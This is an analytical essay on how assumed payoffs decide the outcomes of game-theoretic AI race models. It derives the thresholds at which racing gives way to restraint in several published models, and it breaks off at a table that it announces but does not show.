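# How Assumed Payoffs Decide the Results of AI Race Models, and What Real Values Would Show

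## How race games work and why payoff ratios decide them

An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to build advanced artificial intelligence first. The goal is usually called either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work that people do, or artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. The winner might gain enormous wealth or military power. But a developer might also build a system that nobody can control, and researchers discuss outcomes as bad as human extinction.

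Researchers often study the AI race with game theory because each developer's result depends on what the others do. They have reached different conclusions. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that two countries will race if the advantage of coming first outweighs the risk, and could keep to an agreement if it does not. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argued that states which put survival first have good reason to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the United States and China and found that the result was mutual sabotage. Much of this disagreement comes from the payoffs, which are numbers, mostly assumed by the modellers, for how good or bad each outcome is for each player.

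AI developers may be racing even though racing does not serve even their own interests. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares this to chess champions playing as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Developers say they are racing and plainly move fast, but finding out whether racing serves their interests requires working through the payoffs.

### The four outcomes

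In the simplest race game, two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. This gives four possible outcomes: both hold back, both race, only the first player races, or only the second does.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example involving nuclear weapons. Building an arsenal costs 1, and a country that has one while its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gets 1 (the 2 it takes minus the 1 it spends) and its rival gets −2. If both build, there is a standoff and each gets −1.

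Two countries each choose whether to build or hold back. If the rival holds back, building brings 1 and holding back brings 0. If the rival builds, building brings −1 and holding back brings −2. Building is better either way, so both build and get −1, although both would have got 0 by holding back. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player gains by changing only its own, is for both to build.

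Payoffs determine which game the players are in, mainly by setting each player's best reply to a rival who holds back and to one who races.

| Game | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Mutual racing, though both prefer mutual restraint |
| Deadlock | Race | Race | Mutual racing, which both prefer to mutual restraint |
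| Coordination game | Hold back | Race | Mutual restraint (which both prefer) or mutual racing |
| Harmony | Hold back | Hold back | Mutual restraint |

There is also chicken, in which each player wants to race only if the other holds back.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls the coordination game the stag hunt, after a story from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, and the one who stays goes hungry. Each will hunt the stag if sure the other will too. Katzke and Futerman describe the same kind of problem when they call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma.

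The type of game determines what kind of treaty is needed, if any. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating on a treaty, so the treaty needs penalties. In a coordination game, neither side wants to cheat as long as it believes the other will comply, so the treaty mainly needs verification. In a harmony game, neither side needs a treaty.

Deadlock gets less attention, but a modeller can easily end up with it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a study from July 2026, is an example. In each round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earns 2.4 and leaves the other with 0.6. Both players therefore do better in each round when both are unsafe than when both are safe, but unsafe play carries a risk that builds up over the race. Before counting that risk, a player can expect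 68 units in total if both are always unsafe and 59 if both are always safe. Mutual safety becomes the better deal once the risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%, though different round payoffs would change that threshold.

### Why the units do not matter

These numbers have no natural unit, but predicting players' choices doesn't require one. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) gives the example of a game with payoffs in dollars. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by 5 doesn't change that player's best replies. Neither does adding 10 dollars to the player's payoff in every outcome where the rival makes one particular choice. A player compares its own options while taking the rival's choice as given, so the extra 10 dollars raises each option equally and doesn't affect which is best.

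The players' payoffs therefore do not need a common unit either. We can work out what each country will do without deciding whether a Chinese loss is "bigger" than an American one.

The result of the arsenal game depends on the ratio of the cost of building to the loot. If every payoff is multiplied by a million, both countries still build. But if the cost of building rises from 1 to 3 and the loot stays at 2, each country does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. This is harmony. When the rival holds back, building brings −1 and holding back brings 0. When the rival builds, building brings −3 and holding back brings −2. The switch happens where the cost of building equals the loot, whatever the unit. So the criticism that a model rests on made-up payoffs matters only if the ratios between them are made up.

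Tewolde also proved that rescaling and adding constants in this way are the only changes to individual payoffs that preserve the equilibria of every game. An analyst who converts dollars into well-being, with each extra dollar counting for less, may therefore find different equilibria than if the payoffs had stayed in dollars.

Second, adding a constant that depends on the rival's choice can change the type of game without changing anyone's behaviour. If we add 1.5 to each country's payoffs in the two outcomes where its rival builds an arsenal, mutual building brings 0.5, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a deadlock. Both countries still build, but they would no longer want a treaty of mutual restraint. Adding the same constant to all four outcomes doesn't change the type of game.

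### The simplest threshold

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to a common argument for pressing ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control for superintelligence would be extremely unstable in a tight race because the incentive to break out would be too great. Hunter Ash argued on social media in 2026 that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The post tests these claims with a very simple model.

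If nobody builds superintelligence, each player gets 0. If somebody does, the builder loses control of it with probability q, in which case everyone gets −D, where D is the catastrophe cost. Otherwise the builder gets the prize, W, and the other player gets the loser's payoff, L. The post sets L equal to −W, assuming that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

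With a prize of 10 and a catastrophe cost of 90, the payoffs to one player are as follows.

| Outcome | Payoff | When q is 5% | When q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The player builds alone | (1 − q)W − qD | 5 | −10 |
| The rival builds alone | −(1 − q)W − qD | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −qD | −4.5 | −18 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 5%, where building alone beats mutual restraint, and a coordination game at 20%, where mutual restraint is better.

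To find the point where it switches, suppose the rival holds back. Building pays if (1 − q)W is greater than qD. Rearranged, this says that q must be less than W/(W + D), so the threshold is

q* = W/(W + D).

Ash's threshold of 50% is correct only for a player who considers a catastrophe exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if the catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

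The formula can also be used to work out the payoff ratio from the risk someone would accept. If a decision-maker would accept at most a 10% chance of catastrophe in exchange for an uncontested win, then D is 9 times W for that person. A modeler who assumes a ratio is therefore also assuming how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate.

The ratio is a judgement about values, with no measurement behind it. The post's author calls 9 conservative, because doom means complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction, and finds 99 plausible. One reader replied that W might be as large as D or larger, since the winner could shape the whole future.

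The same reader raised a subtler problem. Getting superintelligence quickly might let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If so, that leader would not value a world in which nobody builds at zero. If N is the value of that world, on the same scale as the other payoffs, the threshold becomes (W − N)/(W + D). With W at 10 and D at 90, a leader who puts N at −10 has a threshold of 20% instead of 10%. A leader who thinks the world is in good shape without superintelligence has a higher N and therefore a lower threshold.

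### Why racing remains an equilibrium

Neither the loser's payoff nor the odds of winning appears in q*. This is surprising, because fear of losing drives most arguments for racing. They are absent because q* applies to the case where the rival holds back, and a player cannot lose to a rival who isn't racing.

Now suppose the rival is building. A player who holds back gets L if the rival's AI is safe and −D if it is not. A player who joins in faces the same chance of catastrophe but has some chance, p, of getting W instead of L. The advantage of joining is (1 − q)p(W − L), which is positive whenever winning is better than losing and catastrophe is not certain. D does not affect this advantage because the rival's decision to build has already exposed both players to the catastrophe. The term −qD is in the expected payoff of both joining and holding back, so it cancels, just like Tewolde's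 10 dollars.

Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium on both sides of the threshold q*. Crossing q* adds mutual restraint as a second equilibrium. In practice, as one reader commented on *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a player can go as hard as possible or find a way to stop the whole game.

With the post's payoffs, a player does better on average by holding back if the rival holds back with a probability above (1 − q)W/(qD). When D is 9 times W, restraint first becomes an equilibrium at a q of 10%. The rival's probability of holding back must be above 81% when q is 12%, and above 44% when q is 20%. Game theorists call racing "risk-dominant" if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to race or hold back (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Here racing is risk-dominant until q reaches about 18%, well above the 10% at which restraint becomes an equilibrium.

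If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence required at a q of 20% rises from 44% to 62%. Ash's worry about losing therefore makes the good equilibrium harder to reach, though it does not turn the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The post's author accepts that reaching the good equilibrium is the difficult part. Above the threshold, a treaty would in principle need no enforcement, but each side would still need assurance that the other was complying.

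The loser's payoff also matters when q is very small. If losing is less bad than winning is good, perhaps because the winner shares many of the loser's values, both players may prefer a race to a pause. With W at 10, L at −4 and D at 90, the game is a deadlock when q is below about 3%, a prisoner's dilemma from there up to 10%, and a coordination game above that.

### When a second racer adds risk

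The model assumes that only the winner's AI matters. The first superintelligence either defeats any later one or prevents it from being built, so a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of its makers) does no harm if it comes second. The model also assumes that a second racer adds no risk, so the probability q is the same whether one player builds or two, and competition does not make anyone careless. Together, these assumptions guarantee that a player whose rival is racing always does better by racing too.

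A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* asked about a game in which everyone is destroyed unless both sides refrain. The author replied that the model as it stands produces such a game only when doom is certain. But if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause a catastrophe, the game can be harmony for every q above some threshold, which depends on how likely the loser's AI is to cause one.

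The boundary between coordination and harmony is the value of q above which a player does better by holding back than by joining a rival who is already building. Let a be the amount by which joining raises the probability of catastrophe. With L equal to −W, joining gains the player (1 − q)W − aD compared with holding back, where W is the gain from swapping a certain defeat for an even chance. Suppose that each AI is independently misaligned with probability q, and that any misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. Then a is (1 − q)q, and the boundary is at q = W/D. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 11%, barely above the 10% at which building alone stops being worthwhile. Nearly all of the coordination regime has turned into harmony, where restraint is best even against a rival who builds. If a loser's misaligned AI causes a catastrophe only half the time, the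 boundary is 22%.

That large change comes from one assumption about whether a safe superintelligence can reliably contain an unsafe one that arrives later, which is a technical question.

The odds of winning can likewise matter in other models. They drop out of q* here because holding back means not building at all. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses only whether to hurry. Hurrying improves a country's chance of being first, so the size of that improvement helps decide which game the countries are in. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium in both regimes.

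### What would have to be measured

To place the actual race in one regime or another, one would need estimates of at least these quantities:

- The ratio of the catastrophe cost to the prize, as the people who make the decisions see it. A head of government, a company's chief executive and a member of the public may have very different ratios.
- The catastrophe probability, and how far it falls when developers go slower. An essay by Katja Grace in Time (2023) put the amount of safety that slowness buys among the factors that can change the game.
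- The value of a world in which nobody builds, since the prize and the catastrophe cost both count from there.
- The prize gap, which is the difference between finishing first and finishing second when no catastrophe occurs. Time asked whether second place means "a small loss or major disaster".
- The added risk from each further racer, and how much one developer's spending on safety protects the others.
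- The lead that a developer gains by hurrying, and how rivals respond.
- The research cost and the safety cost, meaning what a player spends to take part and what it gives up in money or speed by being careful. The threshold q* leaves both out.

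## One-shot models: how high the catastrophe cost must be before restraint is stable

In the simple model behind the threshold q*, a developer who holds back builds nothing. Several of the best-known race models assume instead that someone will build the technology, and that each player chooses how much care to take. The players still choose only once, so we can find the thresholds by comparing a few expected payoffs.

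### Safety as a sliding scale

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

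A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e is called "enmity" and ranges from 0 to 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which makes a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower must cut its own to s − Δ to overtake, and its AI would then succeed with that probability. Counting success as worth 1, the follower's expected payoff is s − Δ if it overtakes and (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is its enmity toward the leader. These are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the safest the leader can be without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster if enmity is 1 and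 a 40% risk if enmity is 0.5.

If the teams are exactly level, the leader's safety is zero for any enmity above zero, however bad the disaster would be. The team with the higher score always wins in this model, so each team gains by being slightly less careful than the other, until neither takes any precautions.

Teams are more careful when neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team then cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because the team faces the extra risk only when it wins, which is half the time. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(2e), so both teams choose complete safety once enmity falls to µ/2.

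### What the scale hides

Because disaster is set to 0 and winning to 1, enmity (e) is the only number left to describe the payoffs. It equals the difference in value between winning and seeing a rival win, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. It therefore falls when the rivals like each other more, but also when the disaster gets worse.

Armstrong and colleagues drew their charts for enmities of 1 and 0.5. At 1, defeat is as bad as disaster, and at 0.5, disaster is twice as far below winning as defeat is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for doom, which correspond to an enmity of only 0.2.

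For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with µ at 2, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives an average disaster risk of 42% at an enmity of 1, 23% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.2. Someone who reads "enmity" as hostility between governments, and sets it near 1 for the United States and China, has assumed without noticing that losing the race is about as bad as a disaster that ruins everyone. An enmity above 1 would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's win, but Armstrong and colleagues left that case out.

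Bova and colleagues used the same model to study a way of shrinking the prize gap. Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner must give away half, and the companies consider money spent on those causes 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 has the same effect as one of 0.5. A leader who is 0.4 ahead then raises its safety level from 50% to 80%, even though the disaster is no worse.

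### When it is dangerous to know a rival's progress

The best-known result of *Racing to the Precipice* is that information can increase the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, the risk of disaster is zero if no team knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both. When capabilities are public, closely matched teams know they are close and cut corners. If each team knows only its own capability, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is weak too.

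This ranking did not always hold even in the original paper, where public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found a more general exception in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by adding luck. In their model, the team with the higher score is more likely to win, but not certain to. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. At m = 0, chance alone decides the race, and as m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

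Public information is riskier than private information only when m is high. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the ranking changes at m = 6, where a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65% of the time. Below that value, luck matters more, so well-matched rivals gain little from cutting corners. Rivals who learn that they are far apart also benefit, because the leader can relax and a distant follower can give up.

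Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model, but it is one of a handful they chose, and they acknowledge that m is difficult to measure. Their enmity value of 0.9 also makes disaster only slightly worse than defeat.

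Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's and neither knows its capability, each side's safety level falls by up to 45% at an enmity of 0.9. This happens because the model splits a fixed amount of responsibility between the two sides, so each side's precautions give less protection. In the earlier example, a risky second AI instead made restraint more attractive, because its risk came on top of the first's and staying out of the race removed that danger entirely.

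### The condition in RAND's model

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, replaced the sliding scale with two options. Each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates, which means giving less attention to risk. Their model has four parameters:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the country that comes second.
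- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace finishes first when its rival accelerates. It lies between 0 and one half.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates.

If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. Suppose the rival stays at the baseline pace. Staying there too brings (A + B)/2. Accelerating brings (1 − x)A + xB − c. The second is larger if

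(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of finishing first multiplied by the prize gap. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this product exceeds c, and a coordination game if c is larger.

For example, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 12, or 20% of the prize gap of 60. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 12 and a coordination game if it is above. The threshold would be 24 if acceleration were more effective (x = 0.1) and 3 if it barely helped (x = 0.45).

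The cost c is an expected cost, so it combines the added risk with the catastrophe cost D. If acceleration adds 5 percentage points to the catastrophe probability, a c of 12 means a D of 240, or 4 times the prize gap. If it adds only 1 point, D must be 20 times the prize gap. Written this way, the threshold is

D/(A − B) = (0.5 − x)/(added risk).

Since x cannot be negative, the game is a coordination game whatever the value of x once D exceeds half the prize gap divided by the added risk. For an added risk of 5 percentage points, that threshold is 10 times the prize gap.

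As in the q* model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large the cost c is, because a country whose rival accelerates bears c whether or not it accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues found a harmony game only if the careful country were more likely to finish first, which they consider unlikely. They list the fixed c as a limitation and note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

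A smaller change is enough. In their payoffs, both countries bear c even if the careful one wins. If the cost instead arises only when an accelerating country finishes first, joining an accelerating rival adds risk, because it removes the chance that the careful country wins safely. With the same A, B and x, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below about 17, a coordination game when c is between about 17 and 40, and a harmony game above 40.

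The model also gives both countries the same c. If the threshold were 12 and one country put c at 5 and the other at 20, the less worried country would accelerate whatever the other did. The more worried country would then accelerate too, since that is its best reply. So restraint is stable only if both countries put c above the threshold. It is not enough for the average of their values to be above it, as it is here at 12.5.

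### Four regimes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines RAND's two options with the luck in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Two states each choose whether to pause or race. Pausing removes all risk of catastrophe, while racing brings a 15% risk if the racing state wins. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. So C is the catastrophe cost as a multiple of the prize, and W is the prize gap, which ranges from 0 to 1. The frontrunner state leads the laggard by Δ. Uncertainty, σ, is the inverse of decisiveness, m, so a σ of 0.1 is the same as an m of 10.

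In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures how much luck affects who finishes first. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins.

They distinguish four regimes by their equilibria:

- In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both states to race. The prisoner's dilemma is one case of this.
- In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. This is a coordination game.
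- In Safe Harmony, the only equilibrium is for both to pause.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The boundaries come from four thresholds, one for each player's reply to each choice by its rival. Let r be the racing risk of 15%, and let P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)) be the frontrunner's chance of winning when both players make the same choice.

| Player | Rival's choice | The player pauses if C is at least |
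|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | Pause | (W/r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| Laggard | Pause | (W/r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) × P − 1 |
| Frontrunner | Race | ((1 − r)W/r) × (exp(r/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| Laggard | Race | ((1 − r)W/r) × (exp(r/σ) − 1) × P − 1 |

For example, suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. A state that races while the other pauses then has an 82% chance of finishing first.

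| Choices | Chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| The player races, the rival pauses | 69.50% | 12.26% |
| The player pauses, the rival races | 18.24% | 12.26% |
| Both race | 42.50% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises a side's chance of safe victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.26 points. Pausing is therefore the better response when C is above 19.5/12.26, or about 1.6, and restraint becomes an equilibrium. If the rival races, racing too raises the chance of safe victory by about 24.3 points and the chance of catastrophe by only 2.74 points, because the rival has already created most of the danger. Racing remains the better response to a racing rival until C reaches about 8.9, and above that restraint is the only equilibrium.

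So a catastrophe has to be 1.6 times as bad as winning is good for a moratorium to be possible, and 8.9 times as bad for the states to adopt one without having to trust each other. Between these thresholds, the states face a coordination game. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, racing against a paused rival gives only a 68% chance of finishing first, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 but the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

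These thresholds would be higher for a moratorium under which nobody builds superintelligence. When both states pause in this model, one of them still goes on to win safely, so each keeps an even chance of the prize. In the q* model, holding back means giving up the prize, so at the same 15% risk the catastrophe must be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times here. The difference is largely due to how the two models define a pause.

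The payoffs in Roussel and colleagues' model fit on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, with an enmity of W/(1 + C), although Roussel and colleagues also present the model as a departure because C can exceed 1. With W at 1, a C of 1.6 gives an enmity of about 0.39, and a C of 8.9 gives about 0.1. The more important change is that a state can no longer choose to be only slightly careless.

### One number doing two jobs

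In this model, the 15% is also the speed a state gains by racing. Safety subtracts from a state's performance point for point, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, so giving up 15 points of safety adds 0.15 to performance. No survey of AI researchers about catastrophe could justify this second use of the number, because a developer could plausibly gain a lot of speed for a small risk, or very little for a large one.

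The following table shows how much this matters by varying the racing risk in two ways. In the middle column, the speed gained changes with the risk, as the model requires. In the right column, the speed stays at its value for a 15% risk. The states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. The first number in each pair is the C at which restraint becomes an equilibrium, and the second is the C at which it becomes the only equilibrium.

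| Racing risk | Speed tied to risk | Speed held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21.3 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

When speed is fixed, a riskier race makes restraint easier in every way. When speed rises with risk, a riskier race makes mutual restraint possible at a lower catastrophe cost but raises the catastrophe cost needed to escape mutual racing, because a state that pauses while its rival takes a 30% risk has only about a 5% chance of finishing first. At a catastrophe cost of 10 times the prize, doubling the risk from 15% to 30% turns harmony into a coordination game only if speed also rises.

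The table also shows that the coordination problem, with its two equilibria, arises because states in this model can choose only no risk or a 15% risk. If we shrink the racing risk toward zero while keeping speed tied to it, the thresholds converge on a C of 4, the coordination regime disappears, and the states go directly from racing to restraint. This agrees with an earlier result of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who let states choose any level of safety and proved that there is only one equilibrium when capabilities are public.

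Roussel and colleagues defend the jump by arguing that governments make coarse policy choices. That may be right for a treaty that bans development outright, but it seems less apt for a company that can shorten a round of testing by a week. The older models may be the better guide for such a company. Roussel and colleagues also suggest adding a third option, in which a state spends more on safety and keeps developing.

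### What a lead changes

A state that is ahead has less reason to race, and the state behind has more. The following table again uses W = 1, a racing risk of 15% and σ = 0.1. A lead of 0.1 is two-thirds of the advantage that a state gains by racing.

| Lead | Frontrunner's chance when both make the same choice | Mutual restraint is an equilibrium from | Mutual racing is an equilibrium up to |
|---|---|---|---|
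| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Mutual restraint is stable only if the catastrophe cost is high enough to keep the laggard from racing, since the laggard is likely to lose if both states pause. Mutual racing stops being stable once the cost is high enough for the frontrunner to pause alone, which it will do sooner than the laggard because it can still expect to win fairly often after pausing. A lead therefore narrows the coordination regime, the range of costs at which either outcome is stable, from both ends.

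The coordination regime has disappeared by a lead of 0.2. The frontrunner then pauses once C passes 1.4, whatever the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. Between these values, the states are in Subversion. Subversion first appears at a lead of about 0.13, where the frontrunner would win 79% of the time if both made the same choice. However large the lead, the laggard pauses once C is above about 4.2.

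Roussel and colleagues write that Preemption is dominant near parity, where the temptation to sprint is greatest. Their formulas don't clearly support this. Racing is the only equilibrium up to a C of 1.6 at exact parity, but up to 2.8 with a lead of 0.1. A small lead can make a moratorium harder to reach, because the laggard will pause only at a higher C and the frontrunner is not yet secure enough to pause alone.

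According to the paper, the room for a moratorium is currently limited but growing. Its evidence is the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. None of this provides a value for C. It is also hard to tell whether people became more worried because they thought a catastrophe would be worse or because they thought it more likely. The distinction matters because, in this model, a higher C always favours restraint, while a higher racing risk can make mutual racing more persistent.

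### Adding catastrophe to a model of rivalry

Root reached the opposite conclusion from Roussel and colleagues by starting without existential risk. In his basic game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the countries' incentives lead them to sabotage each other. He then added "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which made the rivalry worse. He included risks that accumulate as the technology advances, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, only in the last version, where they could create conditions for cooperation. His result therefore supports sabotage as the outcome when catastrophe has no weight, but it doesn't establish how much weight would change that outcome.

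*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, includes catastrophe from the start but gives it little influence on the result. Each country has a strategic stake of 4 in the race and other national value of 1, and a catastrophe destroys both. A lone racer takes the whole stake, while two cooperating countries share it. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both countries hold back, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. After development costs, each country gets 2.5 if both hold back, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it races alone, so each is tempted to break an agreement.

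The paper does not calibrate the 4 or the 1, on the grounds that there is no evidence to guide the choice. If the strategic stake were 2 instead of 4, mutual restraint and racing alone would both yield 1.6, so a country would gain nothing by racing while the other held back. With a stake of 4, a country that loses the race has already lost most of what a catastrophe would take. That stake corresponds to an enmity of 0.8 on the scale of Armstrong and colleagues, if development costs are ignored.

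### Which parameter flips each model

The thresholds below are for two players and use the example values given above.

| Model | Parameter | Where the result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities known | Enmity, which falls as disaster gets worse | The leader is completely safe once its lead is at least equal to enmity. Level teams take no precautions at any enmity above zero. |
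| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Decisiveness | Knowing a rival's capability becomes more dangerous than not knowing it when m exceeds 6. |
| Abraham and colleagues | Shared cost of acceleration | The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when c exceeds a fifth of the prize gap. Harmony never occurs. |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal capability | Catastrophe cost as a multiple of the prize | Restraint becomes an equilibrium at 1.6 and the only one at 8.9, or at 0.8 and 2.2 when luck matters more. |
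| Root | Whether the model includes existential risk | Mutual sabotage can give way to cooperation once cumulative risks are added. |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Strategic stake relative to other national value | The temptation to race alone disappears when the stake falls from 4 to 2. |

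## Models over time: whether a larger catastrophe slows the race

In most of the one-shot models, a bad enough catastrophe makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. Models that follow the race over time differ on whether the risk of catastrophe slows it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when countries deploy AGI. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that danger can lead profit-seeking firms to slow down together without a government forcing them to. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that with enough firms in the market, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

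### Why the catastrophe cost cancels

Tan models two countries that are each deciding when to deploy AGI. Whichever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of an aligned AGI.
- S is the follower's share of that value. Tan expects it to be close to zero.
- π is the probability that the AGI is aligned, so the catastrophe probability is 1 − π.
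- D is the catastrophe cost, which each country bears in full.
- K is the leader's investment, which the follower does not have to make.

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − K. The follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels, as it did in the q* model for a player whose rival is building. Leading is better than following if (1 − 2S)πV is greater than K, which gives a deployment threshold of

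V = K/((1 − 2S)π).

For example, let K be 1, S be 0.1 and π be 0.8. The threshold is then 1/(0.8 × 0.8), or about 1.6, whether the loss from the catastrophe is 100 or 1,000.

The value at which the leader breaks even is very different. Setting the leader's payoff to zero gives

V = (K + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π),

which is about 29 when D is 100 and about 279 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because countries there deploy at an expected loss. If V is 10 and D is 100, the leader can expect −13.8 and the follower −19.2. Both numbers are terrible, but leading is still better by 5.4.

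Tan correctly concludes that a larger catastrophe widens the suicide region. The region widens because the break-even value rises, so more of the deployments that would have happened anyway count as losses. The deployment threshold stays at 1.6, so a larger catastrophe doesn't make anyone deploy sooner.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would slow the race. If it only persuaded both countries that D was larger, nothing would change. If it made them think alignment was less likely, it would have some effect, because a misaligned AGI brings no prize, but the effect would be small. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold would rise only from 1.6 to 3.1.

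Tan therefore looks for remedies that treat the leader and the follower differently. With the numbers above, if a developer whose AGI turned out to be misaligned had to pay a penalty of 100 that its rival did not, the deployment threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 33. A shared loss of 100 has no effect. Nobody could collect such a penalty after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The other remedy is to share the prize. As S approaches one half, the advantage of leading shrinks toward zero and the threshold rises without limit.

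### What the cancellation assumes

The catastrophe term, D, appears in the follower's payoff because the other country has already deployed. The model therefore assumes that if one country holds back, the other deploys immediately, and that the other country's AGI is exactly as likely to be misaligned as its own. If either assumption fails, D again affects whether a country deploys.

Suppose that holding back changes the probability of alignment from π to π′, perhaps because the rival uses the extra time for safety research. If we keep the prize the same, the deployment threshold becomes

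V = (K + (π′ − π)D)/((1 − S)π − Sπ′).

The following table uses the same K, S and π as before.

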